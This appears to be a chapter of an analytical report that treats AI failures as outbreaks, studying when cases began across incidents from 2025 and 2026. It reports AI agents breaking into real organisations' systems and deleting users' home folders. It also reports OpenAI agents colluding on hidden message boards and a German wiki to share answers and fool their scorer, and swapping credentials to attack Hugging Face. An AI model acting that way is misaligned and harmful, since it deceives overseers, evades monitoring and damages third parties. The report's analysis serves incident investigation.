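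The second fault could also have caused smaller waves of failures within its 15 days. Anthropic changed the software on one date, but a session began losing its reasoning only when someone returned to it after at least an hour. Many programmers presumably left sessions open overnight and resumed them in the morning, which would give a peak every 24 hours.

Onset is harder to define for the other two changes. In one of Anthropic's tests, the instruction to write less lowered scores by 3 per cent. A decline that small would show up in an average over many sessions, but nobody could tell from one poor piece of code whether the instruction caused it.

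Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the second fault. Staff needed more than a week to find that fault's cause. A separate curve for each symptom might have helped. Reports of forgetfulness should have begun around 26 March and come only from sessions that had been idle, which would have pointed to something that happens when a session resumes.

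### A growing outbreak from a routing change

Overlapping faults had already confused Anthropic in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a version that could read much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to the model. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic between servers sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ (2025) reported.

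That is a twentyfold increase. If the share was still 0.8 per cent just before the change, then over about two days it grew as much as an outbreak that doubles every 11 hours. Anyone who didn't know about the change in traffic could easily have suspected that the failure was spreading.

Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One garbled the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The other affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The combined curve probably stayed low and flat for three weeks, rose steeply, and then declined during September. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began.

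The end of the curve depended on how quickly the fix reached each service. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, but according to FAUN.dev the rollout finished on Google's cloud service on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September. The late cases would have formed a long tail like the one long incubation periods produce. The tail would have been low, because at its peak the fault affected only 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service.

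The routing fault also produced clusters within single sessions. Once the system sent one request to the wrong server, it was likely to send the user's next requests there too. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users at the time had at least one message misrouted. A self-exciting model fitted to individual requests would probably treat the first bad answer as the cause of the next. Counting each session once, at its first bad answer, would avoid this error.

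### A shared cause with scattered cases

Some shared causes leave hardly any curve. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its agents might have reached the internet. Some test environments, all from one outside company, had internet access by mistake, although the agents had been told there was none. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which agents broke into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. In August, Anthropic found a seventh run, from January. Anthropic (2026) found no coordination between the agents.

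A chart of the seven cases by onset would spread them over several months, and they could be mistaken for unrelated accidents. If the chart used detection dates instead, six cases would fall on 24 July and one in August, and the six could be mistaken for a point-source outbreak. Agents encountered the fault only when Anthropic ran the tests, and even then they rarely attacked anyone, with six cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work, so two agents launched together could have started their attacks many hours apart.

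Four of the six agents attacked the same company because the test gave all four a fictional target with the same name as a real website. Each agent found the site independently. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of transmission when agents have the same instructions.

File deletions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have been similarly scattered. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that users began describing lost files a week after OpenAI released the model GPT-5.6. Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI engineer quoted in Willison (2026), described a handful of the cases. Most often, he said, the agent had full access to the computer without the usual protections, tried to redefine the user's home folder as a temporary one, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

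For a rare failure, the time from release to the first case depends mostly on how many agents are running, so the week's delay need not mean that each agent took a week to fail. If one session in a million deleted the folder and users ran 150,000 sessions a day, the first case would come after about a week on average, even if every session lasted less than an hour.

### Two waves in a single outage

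Service outages involve failed requests rather than misbehaving models, but developers often record them to the minute. On 23 July 2026, a failure during network maintenance disrupted ChatGPT and Codex from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) reports an initial recovery at 11:16 a.m., followed by a second wave of disruption when an infrastructure provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic activated. All services had recovered by 2:26 p.m. If the returning traffic set off the defences, the first wave helped cause the second, but no agent passed anything to another.

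In another outage, OpenAI traced two periods of errors, about an hour and a half apart, to one incompatible configuration update. The first ended at 2:50 a.m. and the second ran from 4:24 to 4:58.

Separating cases by model can explain an oddly shaped curve. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an outage on 16 June in which, for 37 minutes, about 10 per cent of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed. For the next 80 minutes, the errors continued mainly in Opus 4.8, at about the same rate. A curve of total errors would have dropped to a lower plateau, even though the rate for Opus 4.8 had hardly changed.

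One outage comes close to the textbook peak. OpenAI describes a faulty rollout to servers that handled a large share of its traffic. The effect was "significant but brief" because correctly configured servers soon replaced the faulty ones. Exposure began for many requests at once and ended quickly, which rarely happened in the other cases.

### Waves from one model release to the next

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that grew over several months. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose further with GPT-5.4. It fell when OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, then rose again with GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Use of the word therefore came in waves that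 followed the release schedule.

Comparing groups of users was more informative than the curve. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with the personality as without it.

Transmission may have contributed to the later waves. OpenAI explains that developers can reuse a model's responses as training data, which makes the model more likely to repeat its habits. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data. If earlier models wrote those passages, their output helped cause the habit in GPT-5.5. This would then be a mixed outbreak, caused by both the reward and the reused text, with a serial interval of months. OpenAI did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

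### Lining up cases with the rollout

A staged rollout makes the overall curve harder to interpret, but it lets the operator compare when each agent failed with when it received the update. In the earlier example of a faulty update released in three stages, plotting failures by the time since each agent received the update would turn the three growing waves into one peak. The update cannot explain failures that happened before an agent received it. After the Claude Code failures, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for changes that might make its models less capable, which would allow this comparison.

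When several faults overlap, the operator needs one such plot for each change, limited to the agents the change could affect and the symptoms it could cause. In the Claude Code case, plotting every complaint against the 4 March change would not have explained the forgetful sessions, because that fault began three weeks later.

These failures are not a representative sample, because they entered the record only after developers had found a cause. Finding a cause is easier when many users complain at once, or when the failures stop as soon as someone reverses a change. A weak fault with scattered effects, or a mistake that spread slowly through agents' notes, might never get a public explanation. The cases therefore can't show how often agent failures have a shared trigger, or how often shared triggers produce waves. But such waves do occur in practice, even without deliberate batch launches,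 so an operator would need good evidence before putting their probability as low as 5 per cent.

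## What did onset times reveal when OpenAI agents used message boards in 2026?

Twice in 2026, OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep apart used message boards to help one another with their tests. One incident began on an internal server in July and led to the attack on Hugging Face. The other took place on a German wiki, mostly in May and June. In the July incident, onset times alone would have suggested a shared trigger on the first night and transmission over the following days, but the agents' transcripts show nearly the opposite. On the wiki, outsiders can see when agents posted but not what they had read, so how the agents came to gather there is still unclear.

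### The July incident by the clock

On 7 July, OpenAI approved a restart of its tests on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, and its researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help on a server that supplied all the agents with software. This request became the first message on the main board. The table gives the sequence that Wijk and colleagues reconstructed.

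| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents in the transcript collection start |
| 8 July, by 17:00 | Some agents exchange messages on an earlier board |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | First message on the main board |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted on the main board |
| 9 July, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted |
| 10 and 11 July | OpenAI launches more batches of agents |
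| 11 July, about 06:00 | The share of agents attacking Hugging Face starts to climb rapidly |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once |

If each agent that posted on the main board counts as a case, cases rose from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes. Three more hours at that pace would have brought the total to about 2,800, but only 23 more agents posted. A steep rise followed by a slower decline is typical of a shared trigger, so an investigator with only these figures might have looked for something that reached all the agents at about 23:00.

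The curve for the whole week looks quite different. Many more agents joined after the launches on 10 and 11 July, and about 1,200 had taken part by the end of 13 July. The 76 agents from the first night were 6 per cent of them. A daily chart would therefore show a small first wave followed by much larger ones, as if the behaviour were spreading with a serial interval of a day or two.

A chart of cases by detection date would show neither pattern. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates Hugging Face's disclosure to 16 July. OpenAI identified the attack on its own server on 19 July and realised on 20 July that the two were the same incident. If OpenAI had dated every case to that discovery, all 1,200 would have appeared in one bar, more than ten days after the first message.

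### How the board grew on the first night

The transcripts show that the first night's growth came from transmission. Other agents came across the founding agent's messages, noted in their reasoning that they had found a channel between agents, and then worked out how to post their own.

Growth probably slowed because the agents all used the same board. When a disease passes between people, each new patient usually exposes more people. Here a single message could reach every agent that looked at that part of the server, so the number of new cases depended mainly on how many agents were looking. Most of the agents likely to look that night may have done so in the first three hours.

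A shared board also makes it hard to decide who infected whom. An investigator could attribute every later case to the founding agent, or divide each one among the agents whose posts the newly infected agent had read. Either way, the average number of further cases per case is just under one, because an outbreak of 1,200 cases with a single founder has 1,199 later cases. Whether a few agents had most of the influence is more useful to know than the average.

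The transcripts show that an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget joined the board about ten hours after the first message. It took over the founder's notes and began assigning work to other agents, which often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

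### Impossible tasks and new batches

Impossible tasks also contributed by giving many agents the same trigger. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be broken into with the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks tended to look for other ways to get a passing score, and many reached the server as a result. Each agent received its task independently, so it could start looking without a message from another agent.

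However, an impossible task was not enough to make an agent join the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and distributed the tasks evenly, at least 6,000 agents had impossible tasks. Even if all 1,200 participants were among them, no more than a fifth of those agents joined. The share would be smaller if OpenAI launched more than 20,000 agents.

The shared conditions explain the origin of the boards better than their growth. When the founding agent posted its first request, other agents had already been exchanging messages elsewhere on the server for several hours. The founding agent did not know about them, so agents had started messaging independently at least twice. Both boards appeared within about 26 hours of the first launches, as one would expect if similar agents faced similar obstacles for about the same time.

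Agents had also used an older board. OpenAI's technical report dates the first communication of this kind to May. According to CyberScoop's summary of the report, an agent left a note on 12 May asking others to upload a file it needed. The next day, other agents began finding notes like this and adding their own. OpenAI erased the messages when it replaced the server on 6 July, yet agents were messaging again within a day of the first launches. They could not have learned to do this from the old notes on that server.

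The agents may have learned this behaviour in training, which would be a shared cause. *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident primarily to one internal research model, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of it. To tell whether this model was more prone to join the attack than others, an investigator would also need to know how many instances of each model were running.

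The batch launches determined when agents could join the board but did not make them join. A larger batch could therefore have produced more cases even if the board had not become more persuasive. Correcting for this requires the number of agents at risk, but Wijk and colleagues' activity charts include only agents that used the board at some point.

### The founding agent's explanation

The agent that posted the first message misread the timing, as an investigator might. It saw dozens of agents posting within hours and concluded, in the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning, that many agents had "simultaneously discovered messaging". Wijk and colleagues think it did not fully understand its part in inspiring the others.

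Transcripts show that the other agents that found the founding agent's board read its messages before writing their own. The founding agent could see only when others wrote, not when they had first read its messages. Independent discovery was a reasonable explanation for so many posts in so short a time, and it had happened on the earlier board.

### Joining the attack on 11 July

The attack on Hugging Face needs a separate curve, in which a case is an agent that took part in the attack. Early on 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part. The share began to climb rapidly at about 06:00, and hundreds more agents switched to the attack at around noon. Participation eventually passed 90 per cent, which means that at least 480 of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined.

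An investigator who read the first rise as a point source would correctly look for its cause in the hours just before 06:00. At about 04:40, an agent gained access to files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent repeated the result and posted it on the board. A third saw the post, abandoned its own project and posted an alert. These two steps of transmission probably took place within 80 minutes, before most of the other agents joined. Hourly bars would hardly separate the first three agents from the many that followed.

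The transcripts make it unlikely that an outside event, such as a new instruction to every agent, produced this curve. Wijk and colleagues charted when each agent first read the board, first wrote there and joined the attack. Agents that arrived during the attack joined very quickly, while some that had been reading the board for days joined only on 11 July. The incubation period for these longer-standing members could exceed two days if exposure means first contact with the board, but it would be short for both groups if exposure means learning that the attack was working. The second definition fits better, which suggests that agents joined because of this news, since contact with the board alone had not led them to join.

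On 10 July, one agent found and posted working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, and agents later shared methods and results in the same way. An agent's use of a password that another agent posted is stronger evidence of a connection between them than onset times, because it does not depend on accurate clocks. The agents' reasoning also shows their motives: they expected the attack to help the board's joint effort to fool the scorer, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. The high uptake is consistent with the handoff experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which agents often continued harmful work that another agent had begun.

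The evidence lacks a good comparison group, because most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the main board. About 100 came only from the earlier search for signs of intrusion. An investigator looking for attacks that began without the main board could start with those transcripts, although the agents in them may have communicated somewhere else.

The attack's start date also depends on how the start is defined. At about 08:00 on 9 July, the founding agent identified a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, then asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. The agent that found some took up the request at about 09:40 the next day and first gained access to the files on 11 July. An investigator could date the first case to any of these three days. It took about a day for an agent to take up the request, while the alert on 11 July seems to have drawn in other agents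 within an hour or two. Because these delays vary so much, they would not produce regular waves.

### Why so many agents stopped together

On 12 July, timing alone gave investigators good evidence of a shared cause. An agent's budget runs down from its launch, so agents launched on different days should usually run out at different times. The agents that stopped at about 01:30 came from batches with different start times, and Wijk and colleagues had seen no agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out. They concluded that an unexpected outside process had probably killed the agents.

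Participation in the attack then fell sharply. Some agents had stopped running, and others may have quit the attack because it had not produced the information they were seeking about the scorer. A curve of participants would combine the two effects. Dividing participants by the number of agents still running would separate them only imperfectly, because the agents that stopped running included the attack's main coordinators.

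### Six weeks on a German wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers described a second message board on DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki. Their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, covers about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to look up information on the web in several timed rounds, but they used the wiki to share answers. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had used the site (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026).

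The researchers found that agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, on a site other than DSEWiki. Agents first edited DSEWiki successfully on 24 May, when they posted lists of links useful for their tasks. On 16 June, activity jumped and agents began writing to one another directly. They stopped editing abruptly on 22 June, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, and returned only on 1 and 2 July.

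Almost none of this activity could have been ordinary traffic, since people had edited the wiki only 20 times in the past decade. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. If posts and edits are the same thing, that leaves at most 5,000 for all the other days, or about 220 a day between 24 May and 15 June. Edits during the surge averaged about 1,900 a day, more than eight times as many.

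A jump of that size after three quieter weeks suggests that something changed on or just before 16 June. OpenAI may have launched a large batch of agents or introduced new tasks. The agents had also started writing to one another, which could have raised the number of posts even if the number of agents stayed the same, because questions prompt replies. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 self-given names, or about five posts per name. A plot of only the first post under each name would be closer to an epidemic curve, although one agent could use several names.

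The test schedule could also have produced waves of posts. In one example, agents believed they had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a pause of 43.5 minutes, then 65 seconds for the next question. If similar pauses separated the remaining questions and many agents started together, posts would peak about every 45 minutes, whether or not the agents were reading one another's answers.

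One pair of posts is better evidence of transmission. On 20 June, an agent posted a technical trick, and 14 minutes later another agent reported using it successfully. The order, the short gap and the specific content make it more likely that the second agent learned the trick from the first, though the two could have found it separately. If so, the second agent took at most 14 minutes to read the post, try the trick and report back. A single pair is little evidence of the usual serial interval.

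The cause of the 22 June stop is less certain than that of the July stop. The researchers think OpenAI probably intervened, because visits from internet addresses they link to the company began on 21 June. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also cites these visits as evidence that the company knew about the wiki. But the posts would have stopped in the same way if the test had ended on schedule. Visits from OpenAI peaked on 26 June, four days after the agents had stopped. Each agent's start and finish times could settle the question, as they helped to do for July.

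The edits on 1 and 2 July look like a small second wave, nine days after the first ended. Willison notes that they were on a different topic, which suggests agents with new tasks. Those agents might have found posts that a moderator had not deleted, or they might have reached the wiki without knowing about the earlier activity. The dates of the posts are not enough to tell which happened.

Detection dates would be even less useful. A moderator noticed and deleted some of the posts on 2 June, nine days after the first successful edits. The first visits linked to OpenAI came 28 days after those edits, and the public report came 103 days after.

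### How did the agents find the wiki?

Many agents meeting on one obscure site may seem to show that they told each other about it. Wu and colleagues point out that this does not follow. The agents could have shared the address through a hidden channel, but they could also have received common task materials, discovered the site independently or found information on the public web. Willison suggests a further possibility, that training had taught the model where to look. The agents' transcripts could help to distinguish these explanations:

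| Explanation | What an agent's transcript should contain before its first visit |
|---|---|
| Hidden channel | A message from another agent giving the address |
| Common task materials | The address, or a link to it, in the task |
| Independent discovery | A search for sites of this kind |
| Public information | A search result or web page that mentions the wiki |
| Training | A direct visit, with no earlier mention of the address |

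A message through a hidden channel would be transmission, and common task materials would be a shared trigger. Training is harder to classify because it could give later agents a shared cause that includes what earlier agents had done. If agents scored higher because they had used the wiki, training could have strengthened the habit in every later instance.

Activity on other sites makes independent discovery more plausible. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki between May and July. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports activity on at least 14 sites, most with only a handful of posts, though much of this activity is unconfirmed. Agents may have tried many sites and gathered in large numbers only where they found replies. Similarly, travellers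 can carry an infectious disease to many towns but start an outbreak in only one. But agents could also have learned about the smaller sites from each other.

A shared habit might connect the wiki to the July board. On 19 June, an agent on DSEWiki gave a page a name beginning with "ZZZ" so that it would sort late alphabetically. In July, agents consistently began their messages with "zz", starting with the founding agent's first request. Mowshowitz thinks the wiki explains this prefix, although Von Arx and her co-authors believe that the two groups of agents were distinct. But a shared feature may just be common, as with the norovirus strain on the cruise ships. These models may often use the prefix to make a name sort last. OpenAI could test this by giving new copies of the July model a similar server, with no earlier messages and no web access, and counting how many use "zz".
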